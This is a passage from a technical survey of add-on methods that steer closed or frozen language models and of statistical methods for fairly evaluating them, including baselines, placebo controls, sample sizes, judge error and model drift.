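| Model alone | 17.5 | 15.0 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| AlignBeam | 94.4 | 79.6 | 22.3 | 26.0 |
| Fixed opening, written in advance | 97.7 | 82.0 | 23.7 | 29.0 |
| Llama Guard filter on answers | 99.4 | 98.2 | 34.6 | 39.0 |

A fixed opening does about as well as AlignBeam without needing a second model or token probabilities. This makes sense if the first few tokens largely decide whether a model refuses, which would also explain why AlignBeam needs to mix probabilities for only a few tokens. Transferred alignment accounts for only part of AlignBeam's gain, since about half of the gain remained when Chawla and colleagues replaced the safe model with its untuned version.

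The method misses harm that appears later in the answer. On WildJailbreak, a set of more elaborate attacks, the average refusal rate rose only from 19.5% to 21.0%. On XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution, Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate for harmless requests rose from 5.6% to 40%. All the models were open, and most had weak safety training, so the results are a poor guide to how much the method would add to a closed model that already refuses harmful requests.

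Another way to avoid mismatched vocabularies is to compare a model with itself. *SDA* (Xia and Deng, 2026) computes a model's probabilities with and without an instruction such as "be honest", and amplifies the difference. If the instruction raises a token's probability from 0.3 to 0.4, SDA applies the factor 0.4/0.3 again. It applies the factor more strongly when an outside model has rated a first answer as poor. In tests on eight open models, SDA's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 64.4 percentage points for helpfulness and 11.5 for harmlessness. GPT-4.1 both rated the first answers and judged the results, which may have favoured SDA.

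### Replacing probabilities with text

*KnowProxy* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) prompts the frozen model to write out its knowledge and reasoning about a problem, and trains a small model to adapt that reasoning to the target task. It doesn't use token probabilities, but its reported results on reasoning tests match or exceed those of methods that do.

Since the small model takes only text as input, the method works with any vocabulary and with output-only access. It resembles a corrector more than proxy-tuning, because the small model doesn't make a measured change to the large model's distribution. A weak small model can therefore spoil good reasoning. The provider may also regard the training as distillation.

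### What runs on a current closed model

| Method | What it needs from the large model to answer | Current closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Emulated fine-tuning, proxy-tuning | Probabilities at every token, and continuation of a partial answer | One-token choices on a few models |
| Plugin | The same, and probabilities for its training texts | One-token choices at most |
| Gaussian-process substitute | Probabilities for the answer, but few queries in training | One-token choices on a few models |
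| AlignBeam | Probabilities for the first tokens, and continuation from them | No |
| SDA | Probabilities at every token, with and without an instruction | One-token choices at most |
| KnowProxy | Text | Yes |

The one-token choices are possible on OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 models, which still return probabilities when reasoning is turned off. A deployer could use them to sort messages into a few categories or answer yes-or-no questions, as long as the returned probabilities cover all the options. Turning off reasoning may reduce accuracy by more than the small models improve it. Leaving it on would be a problem even if a provider returned probabilities, because the small models need the same text as the large one and have no access to reasoning that the provider hides. For longer answers from a closed model, a deployer can still use the same difference between small models to score finished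 samples and choose among them, as in weak-to-strong search.

All these methods work on open models, but there they compete with fine-tuning. A deployer who can run a 70-billion-parameter model can often afford to train a small number of added parameters, and direct tuning scored higher than proxy-tuning on most of Liu and colleagues' tests. The small models are still useful when even that training is too expensive, when someone has already published a suitable tuned model, or when the deployer wants to adjust the strength of the change for each request.

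## Fair comparisons when the closed model cannot be fine-tuned

Liu and colleagues had Llama 2's weights, so they could fine-tune the model directly and measure how much of the resulting gain proxy-tuning recovers. Customers of a closed model can seldom do this, but they can still learn a lot about an add-on by comparing it with cheaper substitutes, provided they claim only what those comparisons support.

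### What a matched baseline has to match

A matched fine-tuned baseline has four things in common with the add-on it is compared with:

- Starting weights. The experimenter fine-tunes the same version of the model that the add-on leaves frozen.
- Data. Fine-tuning uses the examples, labels and feedback that trained the add-on, and nothing more.
- Goal. Both aim at the same behaviour, and the same test measures it.
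- Tuning effort. The experimenter tries as many settings for the fine-tuned model as for the add-on, and chooses among them in the same way.

If one of these differs, the comparison also measures that difference. Suppose a closed model scores 70 alone and 78 with an add-on, while a smaller open model scores 50 alone and 74 after fine-tuning. The closed system wins by 4 points, even though fine-tuning gained 24 points and the add-on only 8. This comparison helps a deployer choose between the two systems, but it does not show whether the add-on does as well as fine-tuning the closed model would, because the closed system's lead comes from its higher starting score. Lingam and colleagues make this kind of comparison between Claude 3.5 Haiku with a guide and the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their result is useful for deciding which model to pay for.

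### Four claims about an add-on

| Claim | Comparison it needs | Possible on the closed model? |
|---|---|---|
| The add-on helps | The same model without it | Yes |
| It helps more than simple means at equal cost | A careful prompt, examples in the prompt, best-of-n | Yes |
| Its alignment training causes the gain | A placebo add-on, and the add-on answering alone | Yes |
| It matches fine-tuning | A matched fine-tuned baseline | No |

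An add-on can help a great deal and still do worse than a well-written prompt. It can also beat the prompt for reasons unrelated to its training.

The comparisons marked "yes" change only things a customer controls around the frozen model, such as the text it receives, the number of answers drawn, or the second model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and sampling cannot show how the model would respond to that. Two networks can give every answer the same probability but have different weights, so the same training steps can lead to different results.

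A customer with a reward model can use samples from the closed model to estimate the average reward under the tilted distribution p∗, the target of RLHF. This estimate cannot replace the missing score of the fine-tuned model, because fine-tuning in practice only approximates p∗, and supervised fine-tuning can teach answers that never appear in the samples.

### Controls that need only the API

| Control | Rival explanation it removes |
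|---|---|
| Untouched model | The model already behaved this way |
| Carefully written prompt | Clear instructions would have been enough |
| Best-of-n at the same token budget | Any use of the extra computation would have helped |
| Placebo add-on | A second model helps whatever it has learned, for example by tidying the format |
| Add-on answering alone | The add-on does the task, and the closed model contributes little |
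| Training data as examples in the prompt | The data helps, and training a second model on it adds nothing |

The untouched model has to answer the same questions in the same week and with the same settings, because providers change their models and safeguards.

Whoever writes the careful prompt should know the rule and have training questions to test the prompt on. An automatic optimiser is not always a good substitute for that person. In the latest version of their work on advisers, Asawa and colleagues report that GPT-4.1 mini got 64.8% of tax returns right by itself, 58.4% with the prompt optimiser GEPA, and 76.8% with a trained adviser. A person could have kept the original prompt, so the adviser's gain is 12 points rather than the 18 measured against GEPA. The prompt was a better control in their software-repair task. Telling Gemini 2.5 Flash to be efficient made no measurable difference,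 while the trained adviser cut the average number of steps from 19.1 to 14.4 and left the share of solved issues at 61.2%.

For best-of-n, the experimenter has to work out how many extra samples the closed model could generate with the tokens the add-on uses. Suppose a question has 1,000 tokens and an answer has 500. A corrector that reads both and writes a new answer uses 2,000 tokens, and one more sample from the closed model uses 1,500, so the corrector uses as many tokens as about 1.3 extra samples. Rounding up to two in the baseline's favour and adding the original answer gives best-of-3.

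The result is different if the budget is measured in money, because a small model's tokens are cheap. At the prices used earlier, a corrector costs $0.001 per query and another answer from Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.014, so the corrector's budget would not buy one extra sample. An experimenter should state which budget the comparison uses. The model that scores the samples should also be trained on the add-on's training data, or the two systems will differ in data as well as method. Questions with short answers don't need a scorer, because majority voting can choose the answer.

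A placebo matches the add-on in size, position and training time, but its training data lacks the alignment content. A placebo corrector could learn to paraphrase answers, and a placebo adviser could train on randomly assigned rewards. For a scorer, the experimenter can shuffle the labels that mark answers as good or bad. A placebo filter blocks answers at random, in the same proportion as the real filter.

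An untrained add-on is easier to set up, but it can lower the model's performance, which makes the trained add-on look better by comparison. Asawa and colleagues' untrained adviser lowered accuracy on tax returns from 64.8% to 52.0%. The trained adviser beat it by nearly 25 points, twice its lead over the model alone. In software repair, the model took slightly fewer steps with the untrained adviser than with the trained one (13.7 against 14.4 on average), but the share of issues it solved fell to 52.6%. Almost any advice made the model faster, and training mattered because it kept the repairs correct.

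Experimenters can also hold one part of an add-on fixed. Nguyen and Tran-Thanh gave Safety Game and a simple threshold the same risk scores from Llama Guard 3, so Safety Game's 81 additional safe responses cannot come from better scores.

Testing the add-on alone matters most when it can write complete answers. *Prime Once, then Reprogram Locally* (2026) reports a 27.8% gain over GPT-4o on a task, but its method queries GPT-4o only in a single pass during training, and a local model then answers every question. The gain shows that a small specialised model can beat GPT-4o on that task, not that GPT-4o itself improved.

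Lingam and colleagues tested their guide model alone before training. It did better than Claude 3.5 Haiku on school arithmetic, but it solved only 47.5% of KodCode's programming problems, compared with 68.7% for Claude 3 Haiku. The untrained guide is therefore unlikely to have helped with code by supplying finished solutions. This may not be true of the trained guide, which they did not test alone.

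This control is unnecessary if the add-on never sees the question. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) train Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write instructions for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Flash-Lite writes them for a whole task rather than for each question, so it cannot solve the test questions in advance.

To test whether the training data would have been enough on its own, Lingam and colleagues added the three most similar training problems, with their solutions, to the prompt for each question. This raised Haiku's accuracy on arithmetic from 70.9% to 76.0%, while their trained guide raised it to 93.6%. On KodCode, the examples raised the score from 68.7% to 75.3%, and the guide raised it to 84.0%. Three examples gave about a fifth of the guide's gain in arithmetic and over two-fifths in code. More examples might have helped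 more. A million-token context could hold nearly 1,000 examples of 1,000 tokens each, although the cost per query would be high.

### From raw scores to a conclusion

Suppose a pharmacy chain trains a corrector to make its assistant quote the leaflet whenever it states a dose. The chain tests every system on the same 1,000 new questions and counts the answers that are correct and contain the quotation. The numbers are invented.

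| System | Good answers |
|---|---|
| Closed model, usual prompt | 620 |
| Closed model, careful prompt | 740 |
| Careful prompt with retrieved training examples | 765 |
| Careful prompt, best-of-3 | 790 |
| Careful prompt, placebo corrector | 750 |
| Corrector's model answering alone | 540 |
| Careful prompt, trained corrector | 840 |

The careful prompt, which needs no second model, accounts for 12 of the 22 percentage points gained in going from 620 to 840. The corrector adds the other 10, though its maker could advertise all 22.

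The placebo adds one point to the careful prompt, so about nine of the corrector's ten points depend on what it learned. If the placebo had scored 830, the result would mainly show that a second pass helps. The corrector's model gets only 540 answers right by itself, so the closed model is contributing.

Best-of-3, which uses at least as many tokens as the corrector, scores five points higher than the careful prompt. The corrector therefore leads best-of-3 by 50 answers. Suppose that only the corrector was right on 130 questions and only best-of-3 was right on 80. The margin of error on the lead is then about 28 answers, so the true lead is probably between 2 and 8 percentage points.

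The pharmacy can conclude that, on questions like these, the corrector scores about 10 points higher than a careful prompt and about 5 points higher than extra sampling, and that its training causes nearly all of the gain. The pharmacy still doesn't know how the corrector compares with fine-tuning, because it can't measure how a tuned version of the closed model would score. If the tuned model would get 860 answers right, the corrector recovers 100/120, or 83%, of fine-tuning's gain over the careful prompt, but if it would get 960, the corrector recovers only 100/220, or 45%.

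### BBox-Adapter, a case with a fine-tuned closed model

For a time, some vendors fine-tuned closed models for customers, and researchers could use the results as baselines. *BBox-Adapter* (Sun, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared its add-on for GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version of the same model that Microsoft's Azure service had fine-tuned.

The adapter is a language model with only 0.1 or 0.3 billion parameters. It reads a question x and a complete or partial answer y, and outputs a score g(x,y). The combined system aims at

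p(y|x) · exp( g(x,y) ) / Z(x)

which is the tilted distribution with the adapter's score as the reward and β = 1.

GPT-3.5 writes the answer one sentence at a time. The software keeps three partial answers, samples several possible next sentences for each from GPT-3.5, scores all the extended versions and keeps the best three. At the end it returns the highest-scoring answer.

One arithmetic question is about two planes. The second makes 44 trips a day, half as many as the first. The first plane flies three-quarters of its trips to Greece and divides the rest equally between France and Germany. Asked how many trips go to France, GPT-3.5 without the adapter assumed that four went to Greece and answered one. With the adapter, the search kept a partial answer that began by calculating the first plane's 88 trips, and it reached the correct answer, 11.

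Training teaches the adapter to score a good answer above several bad ones. If answer k has score gₖ, the adapter's probability that it is the good one is exp(gₖ) divided by the sum of exp(g) over all the answers. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second answer is the good one, training raises its score in proportion to 1 − 0.24 = 0.76 and lowers the other two in proportion to 0.67 and 0.09. A further term keeps the scores from growing too large. The good answers come from the dataset's solutions, from GPT-4's choices among samples, or from both. The bad answers come from the combined system, so the adapter keeps learning from its latest mistakes.

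Sun and colleagues tested the system on four sets of questions, including StrategyQA, which has yes-or-no questions that require unstated intermediate steps, and ScienceQA, which has multiple-choice science questions. Each reported score is a percentage and comes from whichever of the two adapter sizes scored higher.

| Task | Test questions | GPT-3.5 alone | Adapter, dataset solutions | Adapter, solutions and GPT-4 feedback | Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
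|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA | 229 | 66.6 | 71.6 | 72.3 | 76.9 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 67.5 | 73.9 | 74.3 | 69.9 |
| TruthfulQA | 100 | 77.0 | 79.7 | 83.6 | 95.0 |
| ScienceQA | 500 | 72.9 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 79.0 |

With GPT-4's feedback, the adapter gains 6.4 points on average, 69% of fine-tuning's 9.2. By dataset, it recovers 55% of fine-tuning's gain on StrategyQA, 279% on GSM8K, 37% on TruthfulQA and 107% on ScienceQA. Averaging these percentages gives 119%, which is misleading because fine-tuning gained only 2.4 points on GSM8K, and that small gain inflates the GSM8K percentage. The paper does not mention GPT-4 feedback in the fine-tuning data, so the fairer comparison is with the adapter trained on the dataset's solutions, whose average gain is 54% of fine-tuning's.

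The costs are in dollars, with queries priced per 1,000 questions.

| System | StrategyQA, training | StrategyQA, queries | GSM8K, training | GSM8K, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | – | 0.41 | – | 1.22 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 153.00 | 7.50 | 216.50 | 28.30 |
| Adapter, choosing among finished answers | 2.77 | 2.20 | 7.54 | 3.10 |
| Adapter, sentence by sentence | 3.48 | 5.37 | 11.58 | 12.46 |

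The adapter was much cheaper to train than the tuned model and cheaper to query. But the sentence-by-sentence search cost 10 to 13 times as much per question as GPT-3.5 alone. Sun and colleagues did not compare it with spending the same money on about ten ordinary samples and a majority vote, which is easy to do for yes-or-no questions and sums. Their results show that the adapter helps, but don't establish whether it outperforms simpler methods at equal cost.

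The cheaper version, which chooses among finished answers, gained 3.3 points on StrategyQA and 3.6 on GSM8K. It could run on today's closed models, but the sentence-by-sentence search needs prefilled answers, which the newest Claude and Gemini models reject.

Sun and colleagues ran an experiment that came close to a placebo control. They trained an adapter to guess hidden words in correct solutions, then scored each candidate answer by how well the adapter guessed a word hidden in it. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 scored 67.5% alone, 70.8% with the larger adapter trained this way, and 73.9% with the usual training, which teaches the adapter to rank good answers above bad ones. So about half of the gain on GSM8K did not depend on learning to rank answers. On StrategyQA, both sizes of the placebo adapter scored below GPT-3.5 alone, so the gain there did depend on learning to rank. The control is imperfect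 because the placebo adapter also learned from correct solutions.

The adapters also worked to some extent on models they had not been trained with. The StrategyQA adapter raised the older davinci-002 from 44.2% to 59.6% and the open-weight Mixtral-8x7B from 59.9% to 64.0%, but the GSM8K adapter raised each by less than 0.2 points. The only experiment on harmful text had no fine-tuned model for comparison. In that experiment, an adapter reduced the share of Mixtral's continuations that a classifier judged toxic from 41.9% to 20.6%.

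### Why the Azure comparison was not fully matched

Azure let customers choose the number of passes over the data, the batch size and a multiplier for the learning rate, but did not disclose which layers of the model it trained or how. Sun and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for GSM8K three times, at about $200 each, and got 67.8%, 69.9% and 66.7%. The last score is lower than GPT-3.5's without tuning. Nobody outside the company could tell whether fine-tuning had reached its limit or the training setup did not suit the task.

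GPT-3.5 Turbo was also an aligned chat model before either method was applied. The comparison therefore shows how much an adapter and further tuning each add to such a model, but not whether an adapter could replace its original alignment training. Further tuning might also have weakened some skills from earlier training, which could help explain the small gain in arithmetic.

The two systems also differed in how they produced answers. The fine-tuned model gave one answer at temperature 0, while the adapter chose among many partial answers at temperature 1. The comparison would have been closer if the fine-tuned model had also sampled several answers.

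In a separate test on Mixtral, Sun and colleagues compared the adapter with LoRA on StrategyQA, giving both methods about the same number of trainable parameters. LoRA raised accuracy from 59.9% to 73.8% at the smaller size and 76.0% at the larger one. The adapter reached 66.1% and 65.3% at those sizes, or 44% and 33% of LoRA's gain. This is a better estimate of how the adapter compares with fine-tuning than the GPT-3.5 results, although it covers only one task with 229 questions.

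Few people will be able to repeat the GPT-3.5 comparison on the strongest current models, because OpenAI is ending self-serve fine-tuning and other providers offer it for only some of their models.

### Ceiling effects on models that already behave well

An add-on can gain at most 3 points on a test where the closed model already scores 97%. Most closed models have already had a lot of alignment training, so scores this high are common on public safety tests. Asawa and colleagues found no significant gain on MATH-500 with GPT-4o mini, and suggest that the adviser had nothing left to add. On translation from Kalamang, their adviser raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but raised GPT-5's only from 46.2 to 47.8. A human expert scores 51.6.

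A small gain on a strong model can have a cause other than a ceiling effect. Sayana and colleagues gave two other models instructions optimised for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task was to find the first mistake in a worked solution about matching brackets.

| Model | Before | With the optimised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 42.5% | 47.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.0% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.5% | 80.0% |

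Pro gained 7.5 of a possible 27.5 points. The instructions probably suited Flash better, since Flash's answers had shaped them. Flash-Lite gained the least even though it had the most room to improve, perhaps because it was too weak to follow the instructions.

When scores are already close to 100%, it helps to report the share of failures that the add-on removes. A rise from 97% to 98.5% halves the number of bad answers, from 30,000 to 15,000 in a million, though it adds only 1.5 percentage points to the score. Measuring such a difference takes a large test set.

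Harder questions also leave more room for improvement, but choosing the ones the model got wrong creates a false gain. Suppose a model answers every question in a set correctly 70% of the time. An experimenter asks each question once and keeps the 30% that the model got wrong. The model will get 70% of those right when asked again, even without an add-on. If the experimenter records its starting score as zero, a useless add-on will appear to raise the score by 70 points. The experimenter therefore has to measure the starting score by asking the unmodified model the selected questions again.

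### Unequal effort and overlapping data

Researchers naturally spend more time on their own method than on the baseline. In Ji and colleagues' comparison on Alpaca, for example, the fine-tuned model's learning rate was one-twentieth of the corrector's. Sun and colleagues report the better result from two adapter sizes on each task. If the two sizes are equally good, the higher of their two noisy scores is on average 0.56 standard deviations too high. On TruthfulQA, where the adapter's scores had a standard deviation of 2.4 points, that would add about 1.3 points. Sun and colleagues report no measure of spread for the fine-tuned model's scores.

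An experimenter can avoid this by fixing in advance the number of settings to try for each system and using separate questions to choose among them. Asawa and colleagues gave GEPA as many calls to the reward function as their adviser, and asked GEPA's developers to check that they were using it properly. Sayana and colleagues started GEPA and their own method from the same prompt. None of these steps makes the costs equal, since training an adviser or a prompt writer also requires specialised hardware.

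Overlap between the test questions and the add-on's training data favours the add-on. Suppose 10% of the test questions also appear in the training data, and the system gets 95% of those right but only 70% of the rest. Its score is 72.5%, which is 2.5 points too high, and the overlap does not raise the closed model's score. A search for long runs of identical words finds exact copies but misses paraphrases, so writing some test questions after training has finished is safer.

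Questions from the same source can cause a similar problem without any copying. Lingam and colleagues trained guides on KodCode and also tested them on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems.

| Claude 3 Haiku with | KodCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 68.7% | 73.2% |
| Three similar KodCode examples | 75.3% | 68.7% |
| Untrained guide | 72.6% | 79.3% |
| Guide trained by the Advisor Models recipe | 79.3% | 79.9% |
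| Guide trained by ExecTune | 84.0% | 91.5% |

Training the guide with the Advisor Models recipe raised the score by 6.7 points over the untrained guide on KodCode, but by only 0.6 on HumanEval. The KodCode examples improved results on KodCode but worsened them on HumanEval. ExecTune's gain carried over to HumanEval, which is better evidence that its guide learned something general about programming.

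### Which controls recent papers ran

The table covers four papers that tested trained add-ons on closed models.

| Control | Sun and colleagues, GPT-3.5 | Asawa and colleagues, GPT and Gemini | Lingam and colleagues, Claude Haiku | Sayana and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Improved prompt | No | GEPA on most tasks | No | One round of rewriting, and GEPA |
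| Best-of-n at equal cost | No | No | No | No |
| Placebo | Masked-word and untrained adapters | Untrained adviser | Untrained guide | No |
| Add-on alone | Cannot write answers | No | Before training only | Never sees the question |
| Data in the prompt | A few fixed examples | Hidden preferences stated outright | Three similar examples | No separate test |
| Fine-tuned version | Through Azure | Only for an open model | No | No |

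All four papers show that their add-ons help on at least some tasks, but the evidence that they help more than a good prompt is mixed. Sayana and colleagues' instructions beat GEPA's 91% to 79% on the bracket task and 90% to 68% on logic puzzles about who is lying. On ambiguous pronouns, the lead was 65% to 64%, well within the margin of error. Each test set had fewer than 50 questions. Asawa and colleagues' adviser did better than a prompt that stated every user's preferences, though GPT-4o mini, as noted earlier, uses such lists badly.

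The most useful prompt control for current models comes from Jiang and colleagues' work on unclear agent reports. Adding one message gave Claude Opus 5 about three-quarters of the gain it got from the corrector.

None of the four papers compares its method with best-of-n at equal cost. This comparison matters most for BBox-Adapter, which uses ten times the usual budget on each question, and for the tax adviser, which needs two answers from the closed model. It matters less for Sayana and colleagues' fixed instructions, which require no extra calls, although instructions to check every step may make the model write more. Drawing two extra samples for each of 500 questions would cost only $14, at $0.014 per answer. Running a trained adviser alone on the same questions would cost even less, since it requires no calls to the closed model.

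## Measuring a system that can only be sampled

The comparisons in the last section used counts, such as 790 good answers against 840. To get such counts, a customer samples a model whose answers vary between draws, relies on a judge that makes mistakes, and uses a service that the provider can change on any day. Any of these can hide the add-on's effect or create a difference that the add-on did not cause.

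### Paired prompts and sample size

The most economical design uses the same test prompts with and without the add-on, and somebody marks both answers as good or bad. Prompts on which the two marks agree cancel out. Let r be the share of all prompts on which only the answer with the add-on is good, so that the add-on repaired it. Let s be the share on which only the answer without the add-on is good, so that the add-on spoiled it. The effect is r − s, and the number of prompts needed to detect it is about

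n = 7.84 · ( r + s − (r − s)² ) / (r − s)²

The factor 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)². The 1.96 allows at most a 5% chance of reporting an effect when there is none. The 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the assumed size (80% power).

| Repaired | Spoiled | Effect | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 8 points | 140 |
| 10% | 4% | 6 points | 300 |
| 10% | 6% | 4 points | 780 |
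| 10% | 8% | 2 points | 3,500 |

A deployer who runs 780 prompts and finds 78 repaired answers and 47 spoiled ones can estimate the effect at 4 percentage points, give or take 2.8. This is enough to show that the add-on helps, but gives only a rough idea of how much. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 6,100 prompts. Using different prompts for the two conditions would be much less efficient, requiring about 1,800 prompts in each group to detect a rise from 74% to 78%.

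The 10% and 6% are realistic only if the add-on is almost the only thing that differs between the two answers. This is easy to arrange with a corrector or filter, because the experimenter can draw one answer from the frozen model and grade it before and after the add-on acts. Testing a new prompt or an adviser requires two separate draws, which can differ by chance. If the model has a 70% chance of answering each prompt correctly and the add-on does nothing, 42% of the pairs will still contain one right and one wrong answer, and half of those will look like repairs. Detecting a rise from 70% to 74% then requires about 2,000 prompts.

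Repeated draws reduce this noise, but they cannot replace more prompts. Suppose the add-on's true effect varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the rest of the variation in the 780-prompt example is chance. Four draws on each of the 780 prompts shrink the margin from 2.8 points to 1.9. Four draws on each of 195 prompts produce the same number of answers as the original experiment, but widen the margin to 3.7 points. An experimenter who treats those 780 answers as independent will wrongly report 2.8. Averaging the draws for each prompt before comparing the averages avoids this error.

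### Rare harms

A system can pass every trial in a test and still have a failure rate above zero. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when p is 0.994%, so 300 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, a service that gives a million answers a month could produce about 10,000 bad ones.

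For larger tests the limit is close to 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 trials without a failure, which would cost $420 at the $0.014 per answer used above. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million such trials and cost $42,000, not including the cost of judging the answers.

The limit also rises if the judge misses harmful answers. If it catches only 70% of them, the limit after 300 answers with none flagged is 1.4%. The trials have to be independent, too. A deployer who samples ten answers to each of 30 prompts learns a lot about those prompts, but little about the thousands of other things users ask.

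The limit is less reassuring against attackers, because they choose their prompts and can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Tests of how well a system resists determined users should therefore report both the success rate per attempt and the share of harmful goals reached within a stated number of attempts.

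### Judges and their errors

People can grade a few hundred answers reliably, but slowly, so most experiments use a language model or classifier as the judge. The judge's mistakes can hide a real improvement. Suppose it flags 70% of harmful answers and 7% of harmless ones, roughly the rates reported above for Llama Guard 4. If an add-on cuts the true rate of harmful answers from 2% to 1%, the share of answers the judge flags falls only from 8.3% to 7.6%.

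An experimenter who knows both error rates can work backwards:

true rate = (measured rate − false alarms) / (catch rate − false alarms)

For the first measurement, this gives (0.083 − 0.07) / (0.70 − 0.07), or about 2%. But the result is very sensitive to the false alarm rate. If that rate were 6% instead of 7%, the result would be about 3.5%. When harm is rare, it is better to have a person read every answer the judge flags (only about 83 in 1,000) and a random sample of the rest.

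Judge errors are a bigger problem if the add-on changes how often they occur. The best-known example is an add-on that makes answers longer. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked one GPT-4 model to be either brief or wordy. Its win rate against its own normal answers was 22.9% when brief and 64.3% when wordy. They then fitted a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from the system, the difference in length and the difficulty of the prompt, and used it to estimate the win rate if the lengths were equal. The range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%.

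The same length correction suits an add-on that makes answers longer. But if a corrector adds a warning that the user needed, the extra length is part of the benefit, and the length correction removes some of that benefit. The length correction also becomes guesswork if nearly every corrected answer is much longer than the original, since there are then few pairs of equal length to learn from. Aligner's corrections of Claude 2 come close to this, because they more than tripled the length.

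A judge may also favour a particular author's style. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* that models better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more strongly. An experimenter should therefore avoid a judge from the same family as the corrector or the model that wrote the corrector's training data. Judges can also prefer whichever answer comes first, so they should compare each pair in both orders. If the placebo corrector from the last section wins by paraphrasing alone, the judge is rewarding style.

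A judge's reliability varies greatly with the task. In Jiang and colleagues' 2026 study of agent reports, people broadly confirmed the judge's result, but in Mitchell and colleagues' sample, people agreed with GPT-4 about factual errors only 61% of the time. Results like these do not carry over to a new task, so each experiment needs its own human check.

Comparing the judge with people on a random sample can also correct the result. Suppose a judge finds a gain of 8 points on 2,000 prompts. On a random 200 of them, the judge finds a gain of 9 points and people find 5. The judge overstates the gain by 4 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for the full set is 4 points. However, if the judge and the people disagree on 16% of pairs, a correction based on 200 pairs has a margin of error of 5.5 points. Reducing that to 2 points would take about 1,500 human judgments.

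### Measures that belong together

Almost any add-on can improve one measure by making another worse. For example, a filter that blocks every answer stops all the harmful ones but also all the harmless ones. An evaluation therefore needs to report five results together: how often the system complies with harmful requests, how often it refuses harmless ones, how useful its ordinary answers are, what it costs, and how long users wait.

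| | Closed model | With filter | With corrector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered | 4% | 1% | 1.5% |
| Harmless requests refused | 3% | 12% | 4% |
| Ordinary answers rated useful | 88% | 80% | 87% |
| Extra cost per query | – | $0.0002 | $0.0010 |
| Wait for the first word, median | 1 s | 11 s | 12 s |
| Wait for the first word, slowest 5% | 3 s | 25 s | 29 s |

If one request in 1,000 is harmful, then in a million requests the filter prevents 30 harmful answers and adds about 90,000 wrongful refusals, while the corrector prevents 25 and adds about 10,000. The filter looks best on the first row, but which is better overall depends on how bad the harmful answers are, and a deployer needs all the rows to decide that. Refusals by the provider's own classifiers should be counted separately, since the add-on neither causes nor prevents them.

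### Models that change during the experiment

Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023). The model's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and the share of its programs that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%.

Narayanan and Kapoor objected that this showed a change in behaviour, not a loss of ability. The June version had started to put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted such programs as failures. The first version of the prime-number test contained only primes, so a model that switched from nearly always answering "prime" to nearly always answering "composite" seemed to have become much worse at the task. The change in format still mattered to a deployer whose software ran the code directly.

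Those two versions were openly different. A change is harder to notice when the model's name stays the same. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a fault began sending 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers on 5 August 2025, rising to 16% in the worst hour on 31 August. Two other bugs overlapped with it. Anthropic's own evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

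In April 2026, Anthropic added a system prompt instruction for Claude Code, its programming tool, to be less wordy. Together with other prompt changes, this made the tool worse at coding, and the company withdrew the instruction after four days. Anthropic's internal evaluations had not at first reproduced the problems users reported that spring.

The routing fault also shows how drift can bias a comparison. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same wrong server. If the faulty servers lowered accuracy by 20 points, an experimenter who ran the untouched model during the worst hour and the add-on a week later would credit the add-on with 3.2 points that came from the repair, nearly as much as the 4-point effect in the sample-size example.

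### Tests for a changed model

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that needs only text. The experimenter collects two sets of answers to the same prompts and counts, for each pair of answers to one prompt, the positions at which they have the same token or character. The statistic is

(average match within set 1) + (average match within set 2) − 2 · (average match between the sets)

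If two answers match at 22 positions on average within the first set, at 20 within the second and at 15 between the sets, the statistic is 22 + 20 − 2 × 15 = 12. If one unchanged model wrote both sets, the statistic should be near zero. To test whether 12 is unusually large, the software shuffles the answers between the two sets many times and counts how often a random split gives a value at least as high.

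With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected compressed or watermarked versions of open models with a median power of 77.4%. It also detected light fine-tuning on computer code from answers that had nothing to do with code. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each of which is one model as served by one company. The endpoints offered four Llama models in the summer of 2024, and 11 of them differed from the weights that Meta had published. Each audit cost less than $1. (Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and the paper discloses this.)

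A significant result shows that the answers have changed, but they may not be worse. The size of the statistic predicted differences in coding accuracy only moderately well. A closed model also has no published weights to compare with, so the customer has to compare the endpoint's current answers with its earlier ones.

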